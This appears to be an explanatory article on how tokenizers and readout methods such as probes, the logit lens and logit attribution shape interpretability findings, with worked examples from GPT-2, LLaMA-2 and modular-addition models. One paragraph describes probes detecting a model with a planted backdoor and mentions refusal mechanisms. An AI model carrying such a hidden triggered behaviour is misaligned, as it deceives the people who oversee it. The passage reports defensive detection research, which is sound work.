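# How tokenization and readout choices affect interpretability claims about neural networks

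## Tokens, hidden states and the ways researchers read them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), developers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Much of the research concerns language models, which take in text and predict what comes next.

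A neural network that processes text represents it as vectors, which are lists of numbers. A tokenizer first splits the text into units called tokens, and a table maps each token to a vector. To interpret the vectors inside the network, researchers need a procedure that turns them back into words, labels or scores. People choose both the tokenizer and this procedure, and a different choice can lead to a different finding about the same network.

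### From text to prediction

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is weak by current standards, but it is small and open, and interpretability researchers have used it heavily. In an example from the documentation of TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, GPT-2 is given an unfinished sentence that begins "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to". A good continuation is "Mary".

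GPT-2's tokenizer splits the opening clause into eight tokens, where ␣ marks a space: After, ␣John, ␣and, ␣Mary, ␣went, ␣to, ␣the, ␣store. The comma is a ninth token, and the rest of the prompt adds seven more: ␣John, ␣gave, ␣a, ␣bottle, ␣of, ␣milk, ␣to. The library then puts a seventeenth token at the front to mark the start of the text. Including this marker is a choice of encoding, since OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with it at the start of each prompt. The library's documentation recommends it because the model often behaves more stably with it.

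Every word here is a single token, but a word can also be split into several. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a teaching tool that runs GPT-2 in a web browser, gives the example "Data visualization empowers", which becomes four tokens: Data, ␣visualization, ␣em, powers.

Each token's index in the model's vocabulary selects a row of the embedding matrix. In the smallest GPT-2, the vocabulary has 50,257 entries and each row holds 768 numbers. The model adds the token's row to a vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence. The sum is the first hidden state at that position, $h_0$.

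The layers then update the hidden state one after another. A layer has two parts. Attention lets a position draw on the hidden states at earlier positions (and its own), never later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms each position separately. Each part adds its result to what was already there. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

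The hidden state at any layer equals $h_0$ plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it starts out encoding little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the prediction for the next token can be read from it.

That last step works as follows. The model normalises the final hidden state, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it with the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row $u_i$ for each vocabulary entry. The result for each entry is a single number, the logit. As *Representational Capacity* (2026) notes, a logit is just an inner product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities that sum to one:

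$$z_i = \langle u_i, \mathrm{norm}(h_L)\rangle, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In the shopping example, the hidden state above the final ␣to gives ␣Mary a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, the highest of any token. This logit means little by itself because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. A token with a logit three points lower would have $e^{-3}$, or about a twentieth, of ␣Mary's probability, which is 3.5%. One prompt is weak evidence that GPT-2 can do this kind of task in general, and a careful test would average over many prompts, as TransformerLens's documentation notes.

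### The tokenizer and the two tables

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and training does not alter it. The GPT models use byte-pair encoding. CogSciPrag's course material *Sheet 3.1* lists the first steps: clean up a body of text, split it roughly into words and punctuation, collect the individual characters, and count how often each pair of neighbours occurs. The algorithm then merges the most common pair into a new vocabulary entry, counts again, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size its designers chose. Because the algorithm chooses entries by frequency, they need not match word roots or the place value of digits.

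Vocabularies therefore differ, even within one company. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) runs the same strings through several of its tokenizers:

| Text | GPT-2 and GPT-3 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| antidisestablishmentarianism | ant / idis / establishment / arian / ism | ant / idis / establish / ment / arian / ism | ant / idis / est / ablishment / arian / ism |
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 5 tokens | 7 tokens | 7 tokens |
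| お誕生日おめでとう ("happy birthday") | 14 tokens | 9 tokens | 8 tokens |

The sum grows from five tokens to seven because the GPT-4 and GPT-4o tokenizers separate the space from a following digit. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the nine-character Japanese greeting into fourteen tokens, some of which are unreadable fragments of a character. Even when the tokenizers share a token, its number can differ. "2" is entry 17 in all three, but "ism" is entry 1042 for GPT-2, 2191 for GPT-4 and 2367 for GPT-4o, so row 1042 of GPT-4's table belongs to a different token.

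The vocabulary also limits what a researcher can read from a hidden state. GPT-2 has no entry for ␣empowers, so a readout that lists vocabulary entries can never list that word, whatever the hidden state contains. At best it will list the fragment ␣em, which could be the start of many words.

The embedding and unembedding matrices both have one row per vocabulary entry, so a model can use the same matrix for both. This is called weight tying, and models that do it, such as GPT-2, have tied embeddings. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* prints both of GPT-2's matrices at 50,257 by 768, and they contain the same roughly 38.6 million numbers.

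Weight tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate that the input and output embedding tables account for over 73% of the parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and about 9% in the 2.8-billion one. Alibaba's Qwen3 family follows this pattern, with tied tables up to 4 billion parameters and separate ones from 8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 as models that tie their tables, and DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo-2 as models that do not.

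In comparisons by Lopardo and colleagues, the shared table resembled an untied model's output table more than its input table. They compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied. They fitted the best linear map between each pair of tables and measured the cosine similarity of matching rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The tied table scored 0.719 against the untied model's output table and 0.525 against its input table. A comparison of GPT-Neo with Pythia gave the same ordering, 0.637 to 0.507. The OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, so tying was not the only difference between them. But when the researchers amplified the training signal that reaches the table from the input side, the shared table's bias towards the output table shrank. This is decent evidence for their explanation that the output side dominates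 the shared table early in training.

*Representational Capacity* finds that in untied models, a token's input vector and output vector are largely perpendicular. This affects what researchers see when they read early hidden states with $W_U$. In a tied model, the output table contains the token's input vector, and a vector's dot product with itself tends to be large, so the readout will often return the input token. There is no such reason to expect the input token from an untied model. The first-layer readouts of the two models could therefore look quite different even if their computations are not deeply different.

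### Probes, lenses and interventions

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states. The researcher runs the model over labelled examples, say words with their parts of speech, collects the hidden states $h_\ell$ at one layer, and fits

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\, h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}}),$$

where $g$ is softmax for a choice between categories and does nothing for a numerical target. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, a weighted sum is enough to recover the label from that layer. High accuracy can still mislead, since the probe may have latched on to something that merely goes along with the label, such as word frequency. Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and looking at the difference in accuracy. Low accuracy does not prove the information absent either, because it may be there in a form that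 a weighted sum cannot extract. And as course notes from Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, point out, a probe needs its set of labels in advance. It can only find what somebody thought to look for.

The logit lens needs neither labels nor training. It takes the model's own final step and applies it early, to the hidden state at some middle layer:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

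The lens outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and researchers usually look at the top few. Applying it at each layer above the final ␣to of the shopping sentence would show where ␣Mary first enters the list and how it rises. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first at the final layer. The lens gives the prediction that would result if the model skipped all its remaining layers. This method relies on the middle layers using the same coordinates as the last one, and often they don't.

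An intervention changes a hidden state, or some other internal quantity, while the model is running, and checks whether the output changes in the way a claim predicts. One form is erasure. If a probe has found a direction $w$ that carries some property, the researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and lets the run continue. Another form is activation patching. Here one might run the shopping sentence twice, the second time with John and Mary exchanged, copy a hidden state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer flips. If it does, the copied state carries something the model uses to choose the name.

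A probe or a lens can show that information is decodable from a hidden state, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested both in tiny two-layer models trained on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the model has to predict which bracket closes next. Probes could decode the nesting depth at each position, which for that string runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, but erasing the depth directions barely changed accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link.

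Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the vectors that attention uses to match one position with another, and there depth and distance did help determine where the crucial link pointed. Describing depth as "decodable but unused" therefore fit the results of one intervention but was too strong for the other. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that if erasing something changes nothing, the model may hold a second copy or have another route to the answer. Erasure can also damage information it was not meant to touch.

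*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar gap in a full-sized language model, Google's Gemma. It looked for the realization effect, in which people gamble differently after a loss they have cashed out than after one that exists only on paper. A linear readout recovered the relevant condition from the residual stream, but pushing the hidden states along the readout's direction did not control the model's choices. The result covers one model and one kind of numerical task.

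Decoding is still useful for detection. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes on a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. The probes separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Such a probe can raise an alarm whether or not the model itself uses the direction the probe found, but its accuracy doesn't explain how the model produces the behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to a model's refusals of harmful requests. A good probe shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If an intervention on that layer succeeds, it shows that the change alters refusals under the conditions tested, which is not enough to claim that *the* refusal mechanism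 has been found.

### What can change, and what might remain

Joshi and colleagues compare a model to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings seem identical when people look at them, weigh them or pick them up, and only a magnet reveals the difference. What people can learn about a model likewise depends on how they interact with it. An interpretability claim is always about a model under a particular encoding and readout, and parts of the claim may not hold when either one changes.

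The answer depends on what exactly has changed. One possibility is to rewrite the same model in other coordinates. Take a rotation $R$, for which $R^\top R$ is the identity. Then

$$W_U h = (W_U R^\top)(R h),$$

so a network that holds $Rh$ in place of $h$, with its weights altered to match, produces the same logits (setting normalisation aside). Its behaviour is identical on every input. If someone had claimed that the 300th number in the hidden state stands for something, the claim would now be false of a network that does exactly the same thing. It was a claim about how somebody had written the network down.

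A researcher can also keep the model unchanged and read the same hidden states with a probe instead of the logit lens, or score the same output differently. The computation is the same, so any disagreement between the two results comes from the readouts. The disagreement doesn't show which result is right, and both may be right if one tracks what the hidden state contains and the other tracks what the model is about to output.

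By contrast, changing how the input is encoded changes the computation itself. GPT-2 can receive ␣Mary as one token or as several smaller ones that spell the same name. Developers can train a new model on numbers split into single digits, or feed a language model vectors from an image network in place of word embeddings. A finding that disappears after such a change may still have been true of the original setup. A newly trained model also differs in its random starting weights and often in its data, as with the two OLMo runs, so the tokenizer is not necessarily the cause.

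## Choices of coordinates that leave the model's output unchanged

Rewrites besides rotation also leave a model's predictions unchanged, but they alter results that researchers routinely report, such as how much an attention head contributes to a logit or which tokens lie closest together.

### Adding the same vector to every row

Suppose someone adds one vector $c$ to every row of $W_U$. Writing $h$ for the final hidden state after normalisation, the logit of token $i$ becomes

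$$\langle u_i + c,\, h\rangle = \langle u_i, h\rangle + \langle c, h\rangle = z_i + k.$$

The extra term $k$ varies with $h$, but it is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_i+k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+k}} = \frac{e^k e^{z_i}}{e^k\sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_i.$$

This property is softmax's shift invariance. Take a toy model with two-dimensional hidden states and three tokens, at a position where $h = (2,1)$, and add $c = (-1,0)$:

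| Token | Row before | Logit before | Row after | Logit after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | 24.5% |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (−1, 1) | −1 | 9.0% |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 66.5% |

Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't favor either table. ␣Mary's logit in the shopping sentence could have been ten points lower, or even negative, with her probability unchanged, as long as all the other logits shifted by the same amount. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) makes the same point about image classifiers, where nothing in training pushes this common shift to have any systematic relation to what is in the image. Multiplying all the logits by a constant, however, does change the probabilities.

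### Dividing a logit among components

Because the final hidden state is the sum of what components such as attention heads have added, $h = \sum_k h^{(k)}$, each logit is a sum too:

$$z_i = \sum_k \langle u_i, h^{(k)}\rangle.$$

Direct logit attribution credits each component with a share of a token's logit. Normalisation complicates this slightly because the model divides the sum of the components' outputs by a number that depends on the sum itself. Researchers usually hold that number at its value from the actual run and divide each component's output by it.

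In the toy model, let one component write (2,0) and another write (0,1). With the original table, the first component contributes all of A's logit, which is 2. With the shifted table, it contributes 0. Someone who looked only at A's logit would call this component essential in one version and irrelevant in the other, although both versions make the same predictions.

The difference between A's logit and B's does not have this problem. The first component contributes $2 - 0 = 2$ to it before the shift and $0 - (-2) = 2$ after, because $c$ cancels:

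$$\langle (u_A + c) - (u_B + c),\, h^{(k)}\rangle = \langle u_A - u_B,\, h^{(k)}\rangle.$$

The second component contributes −1 both times. This is one reason circuit studies often score a model by a logit difference. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation when it breaks logits down into features learned from $W_U$. Every row of $W_U$ includes the same average row, whose contribution cancels when two tokens' logits are compared.

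A logit difference still depends on which token the researcher picks for comparison. The first component contributes 2 to A minus B but nothing to A minus C, since it raises A and C equally. Likewise, the difference between the ␣Mary and ␣John logits shows which components raised one name more than the other. A component that raised both names equally would contribute nothing to this difference, even if it was the reason GPT-2 predicted a name at all.

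### Centring and folding

A common convention is to centre $W_U$ by subtracting the average row from every row. The average row in the toy model is (2/3, 2/3), and the centred logits are 0, −1 and 1. These happen to equal the logits in the table above, but the first component now contributes 2/3 to A's logit and the second contributes −2/3. The first component's contribution to A's logit is therefore 2, 0 or 2/3 depending on the version of the model, and two of these values come from versions with the same logits.

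The centred answer at least has a clear meaning, which is how much more a component adds to one logit than to the average logit. The first component adds 2, 0 and 2 to the three original logits, an average of 4/3, so it gives A 2/3 more than the average. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, centring makes researchers less likely to be misled by components that add something to every logit. This seems a sensible default, but the average gives every vocabulary entry the same weight, including fragments the model almost never predicts, so it would change with a different tokenizer.

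The second convention concerns the gain. After rescaling a hidden state, GPT-2's normalisation (LayerNorm) multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned bias. Writing $g$ for the gains, $b$ for the bias and $\hat h$ for the rescaled state,

$$W_U\,(g \odot \hat h + b) = \big(W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\big)\,\hat h + W_U b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Folding means storing $W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$ as the new unembedding matrix and $W_U b$ as a bias on the logits. The outputs stay the same.

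Leaving out the gain produces wrong logits, and taking logit differences does not correct the error. If the toy model's gains are (3,1), a state of (2/3, 1) before the gain gives the same $h = (2,1)$ as before. Multiplying (2/3, 1) by the original rows gives A a logit of 2/3 and B a logit of 1, so B appears to lead A by 1/3, although A actually leads B by 1. Multiplying it by the folded rows A = (3,0), B = (0,1) and C = (3,1) gives the correct logits.

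TransformerLens can make two further changes:

- It can centre the weights that write to the residual stream, so that each component's output sums to zero across the coordinates. LayerNorm subtracts that average anyway. RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that many newer models use, does not subtract it, and the documentation says to leave this step off for such models.
- It can move the attention heads' value biases into one bias for the layer. The attention weights add up to 1, so a head's value bias adds the same vector whatever the text is.

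Moving the value biases also changes how much credit each head gets, including for a logit difference, though the layer's total stays the same. Logit differences remove the ambiguity that comes from softmax, but not the ambiguity in how to divide the hidden state into components.

For years, TransformerLens folded the gain and centred the weights when loading a model. Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* that the new loader leaves the published weights unchanged unless the user asks for processing. The library still recommends processing for direct logit attribution and the logit lens, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes attributions from raw weights as "different (wrong)". "Wrong" is fair when the gain is missing, but centring alone only makes the attributions different. The logit lens gives the same ranking and probabilities at every layer with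 the centred or uncentred table, and only the raw scores change. Anyone comparing single-logit attributions from two papers needs to know which loader each paper used.

### Cosine similarity and nearest neighbours

Researchers often ask which tokens a model treats as similar, and answer by comparing rows of $W_U$ (the same kind of comparison can turn up abnormal tokens). The usual measure is cosine similarity,

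$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Folding the gain rescales the axes, which can change the answer. In the following table, the first coordinate of every row is multiplied or divided by 3 and the hidden state's first coordinate is scaled inversely, so the logits stay at 2, 1 and 3.

| First coordinate of each row | Hidden state | cos(A, C) | cos(B, C) | Nearest token to C |
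|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | A and B tie |
| Times 3 | (2/3, 1) | 0.95 | 0.32 | A |
| Divided by 3 | (6, 1) | 0.32 | 0.95 | B |

Centring also changes cosine similarities. A and B are perpendicular in the original table, but after centring their cosine similarity is −0.8. The effect can be large in real models. GPT-Neo's embeddings share a large constant offset, and their cosine similarities are not very informative until the offset is subtracted.

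Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give the general form. For any invertible matrix $S$ and any vector $c$, the replacement

$$u_i \rightarrow S u_i + c, \qquad h \rightarrow S^{-\top} h$$

leaves every probability unchanged. The proof takes one line, since $\langle S u_i, S^{-\top} h\rangle = \langle u_i, h\rangle$ and softmax ignores the rest. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) checked it numerically with 100 random rewrites of a 32-dimensional, ten-class softmax. Over 1,000 hidden states, no probability moved by more than about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error. Park and colleagues conclude that training does not pick out an inner product, so there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosine similarity to track meaning.

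A change of coordinates also affects probes and steering vectors differently. A linear probe reads a hidden state through an inner product, as a row of $W_U$ does, whereas researchers add a steering vector to the hidden state. If a probe and a steering vector are both (1,1), their cosine similarity is 1. Stretching the first axis of the hidden states by 3 turns the steering vector into (3,1), and the probe has to become (1/3, 1) to keep giving the same readings. Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's reading by 2, but the cosine similarity has dropped to 0.6. Software stores both as lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to compare them as if they were the same kind of object.

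Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that if a quantity changes under a rewrite that preserves the model's function, it is a property of how the model is written down, not of the function it computes. They sort common measurements by which rewrites leave them unchanged. Any invertible linear map preserves ranks and whether one subspace contains another. Rotation and uniform scaling preserve angles between directions, but stretching a single axis does not. Even uniform scaling changes lengths and distances.

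A reasonable objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the actual network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but answer that a researcher who wants to claim more than that should show the same geometry in other training runs. That seems right to me, because we can use algebra to work out which quantities could have come out differently, but we need further runs to find out whether they do.

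### Where the freedom ends

The general rewrite applies to the hidden state after the final normalisation. GPT-2 has one gain per axis at that point, so rescaling an axis gives another model with the same architecture. Mixing the axes with a general $S$ would require an extra matrix.

In the middle of the network, even stretching one axis changes the model's output. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of its mean squared coordinate, so it leaves (1,1) unchanged but turns the stretched vector (3,1) into roughly (1.34, 0.45). The second coordinate shrinks even though only the first was stretched. The amount of shrinkage varies with the hidden state, so no fixed change to the next layer's weights can undo it. Rotations preserve length, so the next layer's weights can undo them exactly once RMSNorm's gains have been folded into those weights. With LayerNorm, the rotation must also commute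 with the subtraction of the mean.

Attention allows more freedom in the choice of coordinates. A head compares positions through inner products between query and key vectors, so any invertible linear change to the queries can be offset by a corresponding change to the keys. Yao and colleagues point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding some stored keys according to their cosine similarities. KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two versions of a model that compute the same function. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions, restricts the allowed changes but does not eliminate them.

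Tied embeddings limit these choices, because adding $c$ to every row of the shared table also adds $c$ to every first hidden state. In GPT-2, subtracting $c$ from every position vector restores the original sum. Models without position vectors lack this simple fix, and stretching an axis of the shared table changes the input even in GPT-2. Researchers can avoid these problems by giving the model separate input and output copies of the table and changing only the output copy.

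Some models also break shift invariance itself. Gemma 2 passes its logits through a soft cap, for which ML Notes' *Logit Soft-Capping* (2025) gives the formula

$$\mathrm{softcap}(z) = t \tanh(z/t).$$

A soft cap squeezes every logit into the range from $-t$ to $t$, and it squeezes large logits more than small ones. With a cap of $t = 3$, the toy model's original logits become 1.75, 0.96 and 2.28, which gives C a probability of 54%. The shifted logits 0, −1 and 1 become 0, −0.96 and 0.96, which gives C a probability of 66%. Centring $W_U$ would therefore change such a model's predicted probabilities. The cap also means that components' contributions no longer add up to the final logit, though they still add up to the logit before the cap. He and colleagues left two Gemma 4 models out of their main comparison for this reason.

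### The causal inner product

If training does not determine a geometry, researchers could choose one on other grounds. Park and colleagues propose basing the choice on which concepts can vary independently. They treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays fixed, and estimate its direction from pairs of words. For example, the male-to-female direction comes from differences such as the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, but sex and the choice between English and French are, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations.

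A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues assume that if someone draws a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept carries no information about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French should not help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space. Even then, one free number per dimension remains. They set all of these to 1, admitting that they have no principle for doing so, and obtain

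$$\langle a, b\rangle_C = a^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\, b,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the rows of $W_U$. Using this inner product amounts to whitening the rows, or rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction.

The formula solves the coordinate problem by making the inner product between two concept directions the same in every version of the model. Replacing each $u_i$ with $S u_i + c$ multiplies the concept directions by $S$ and changes the covariance to $S\,\mathrm{Cov}(u)\,S^\top$, and the two changes cancel in the inner product. The formula also connects reading with steering, because if $\bar u$ is a concept's direction among the rows, then $\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\bar u$ is the vector to add to a hidden state to promote that concept.

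Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions largely formed sensible groups, such as verb forms and language pairs. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the top prediction and pushed "king" out of the top five. Across their test prompts, the same vector raised "queen" relative to "king" but left "King" relative to "king" roughly unchanged.

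Ordinary cosine similarity also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, perhaps because of how the weights were initialised or regularised. It did worse on the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, it failed to capture the concepts' meaning, but the causal inner product still worked. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma's tied embeddings may be responsible.

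The tokenizer limits which concepts anyone can study this way. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no row of its own and the researchers had to drop it. The French words "bas" and "est" have rows, but their tokens also appear inside "basalt" and "estuary", which adds noise to their vectors.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. In the toy model, which is an extreme case, whitening turns the three tokens into the corners of an equilateral triangle. It would do the same to any three rows that do not lie on a line, so we learn nothing about the model from the triangle. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, which is too many for whitening to force an exact pattern. But random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a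 cosine similarity of only about 1/64 in magnitude, so we should expect near-perpendicular directions by default.

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, a follow-up by Park et al., extends the method from contrasting pairs to categories such as animals and mammals. Golechha and colleagues ran its code on emotions and found that words for joy were roughly perpendicular to sadness, where one would expect them to point in the opposite direction. Made-up categories, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", produced similar pictures, as did a random, untrained unembedding matrix. These controls undermine any argument that a model has learned concepts because they are perpendicular. They do not refute the steering results or explain why the exceptions in LLaMA-2 group by meaning.

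Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, looked for a practical benefit of the causal geometry. They mapped concept directions from one language into another and measured how closely they matched the directions found directly in that second language. Whitening with the real covariance beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of 68 combinations of model and language pair. Whitening with a fake covariance, which had the same variances but in random directions, did so in 51.0%. The particular directions of the covariance therefore made no detectable difference. This result counts against one use of the causal geometry more than against the inner product itself, partly because they scored the matches with ordinary cosine similarity, which depends on the coordinates.

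Another of their findings fits the theory better. Across the 17 models, concept directions taken from hidden states lay mostly where the rows of $W_U$ vary little, while differences between the rows lay mostly where the rows vary a lot. One would expect such a contrast from Park and colleagues' formula for steering vectors, because multiplying by the inverse covariance shrinks the high-variance parts of a direction and enlarges the low-variance ones.

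## Addition and the way numbers are split into tokens

Unlike adding the same vector to every row of $W_U$, splitting a number into different tokens changes a model's predictions, because it changes the inputs the model receives and the outputs it has to produce. Addition shows the consequences clearly, since researchers can train small models on addition alone and check every answer.

### Single digits, groups of three and alignment

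Byte-pair encoding follows frequency, so it splits numbers haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example of a vocabulary with a token for 710 but none for 711. Many developers have since adopted a fixed rule:

| Rule | 8302080 becomes | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever byte-pair encoding finds | depends on the vocabulary | GPT-3, Claude 2.1, the first OLMo |
| One token per digit | 8 / 3 / 0 / 2 / 0 / 8 / 0 | PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen |
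| Up to three digits, from the left | 830 / 208 / 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |

With groups from the left, the parts of a sum often fail to line up. Singh and Strouse's example is 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830 / 208 / 0 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 118 / 315 / 36 |
| From the right | 8 / 302 / 080 | 3 / 529 / 456 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

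When the numbers in 8302 + 3529 = 11831 are split into groups of three digits from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the groups in the same position, since 8 + 3 = 11 and 302 + 529 = 831. Splitting from the left gives 830|2, 352|9 and 118|31, and neither group in the answer is the sum of the groups in its position.

OpenAI's interface accepts text, not tokens, so Singh and Strouse used commas to force right-to-left grouping, as in 8,302,080. On sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 75.6% to 97.8%, and that of GPT-4 from 84.4% to 98.9%. The likely cause is the alignment of the digit groups. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hashes worked about as well as commas, so the improvement probably wasn't due to people usually writing large numbers with commas. Separators that kept the left-to-right groups did not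 help, so it probably wasn't due to extra tokens giving the model more steps of computation either.

The errors support the same conclusion. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of the sums right with digits grouped from left to right. In almost all the sums it got wrong, it got the first three digits right but missed the fourth, where the answer's second token begins. The number of carries made little difference.

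Newer models mostly don't have this problem. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight frontier models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and found them excellent at addition even with little or no reasoning. Harder operations such as division still took thousands of reasoning tokens per calculation. Formatting can still affect accuracy. In *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026), some models did as well or better with correctly placed commas, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse on formatted numbers.

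Two models that both add correctly can be solving different problems if their tokenizers split numbers differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses the example 347 + 231. A model with three-digit tokens has to produce 578 in one step. A model with single-digit tokens can produce the 5 first and leave the 7 and the 8 for later steps, though it must check that nothing carries into the hundreds. A circuit found in the first model therefore may not exist in the second.

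An extra token can also give the model a place to store an intermediate value. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. The network represented the incoming carry at these spaces. A researcher might not find an explicit carry in a model trained on another format.

Some findings hold across tokenizers. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found the same qualitative patterns in how Qwen3 and Olmo3 compare measurements, although Qwen3 mostly tokenizes numbers digit by digit and Olmo3 mostly tokenizes them in groups of three.

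### Adding on a clock

The best-understood addition circuits come from models in which every number is one token. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The input is the two numbers followed by an equals sign. Before training, nothing in this encoding indicates that 5 comes after 4, because each number is a separate row of the embedding matrix.

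The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon fitted those, but it took roughly 10,000 passes through the data to generalise to the rest, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then it had arranged the numbers on circles. A clock works on the same principle, since moving the hour hand three hours on from ten brings it to one.

In the network, the embedding of a number $a$ supplies $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$ for a few frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. Call the angles of the two inputs $\theta = w_k a$ and $\varphi = w_k b$. Attention and the MLP compute the cosine and sine of their sum, which is $w_k(a+b)$:

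$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\sin\varphi,$$
$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\sin\varphi + \sin\theta\cos\varphi.$$

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer $c$:

$$z_c \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. For $k = 14$, a candidate that is off by 8 still scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a whole turn. For $k = 35$ the same candidate scores −0.99, which rules it out. This network used five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

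After noticing the periodic pattern, Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network relied on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) considerably, while removing everything except these five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions for the sines and cosines of these frequencies from the MLP's output, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

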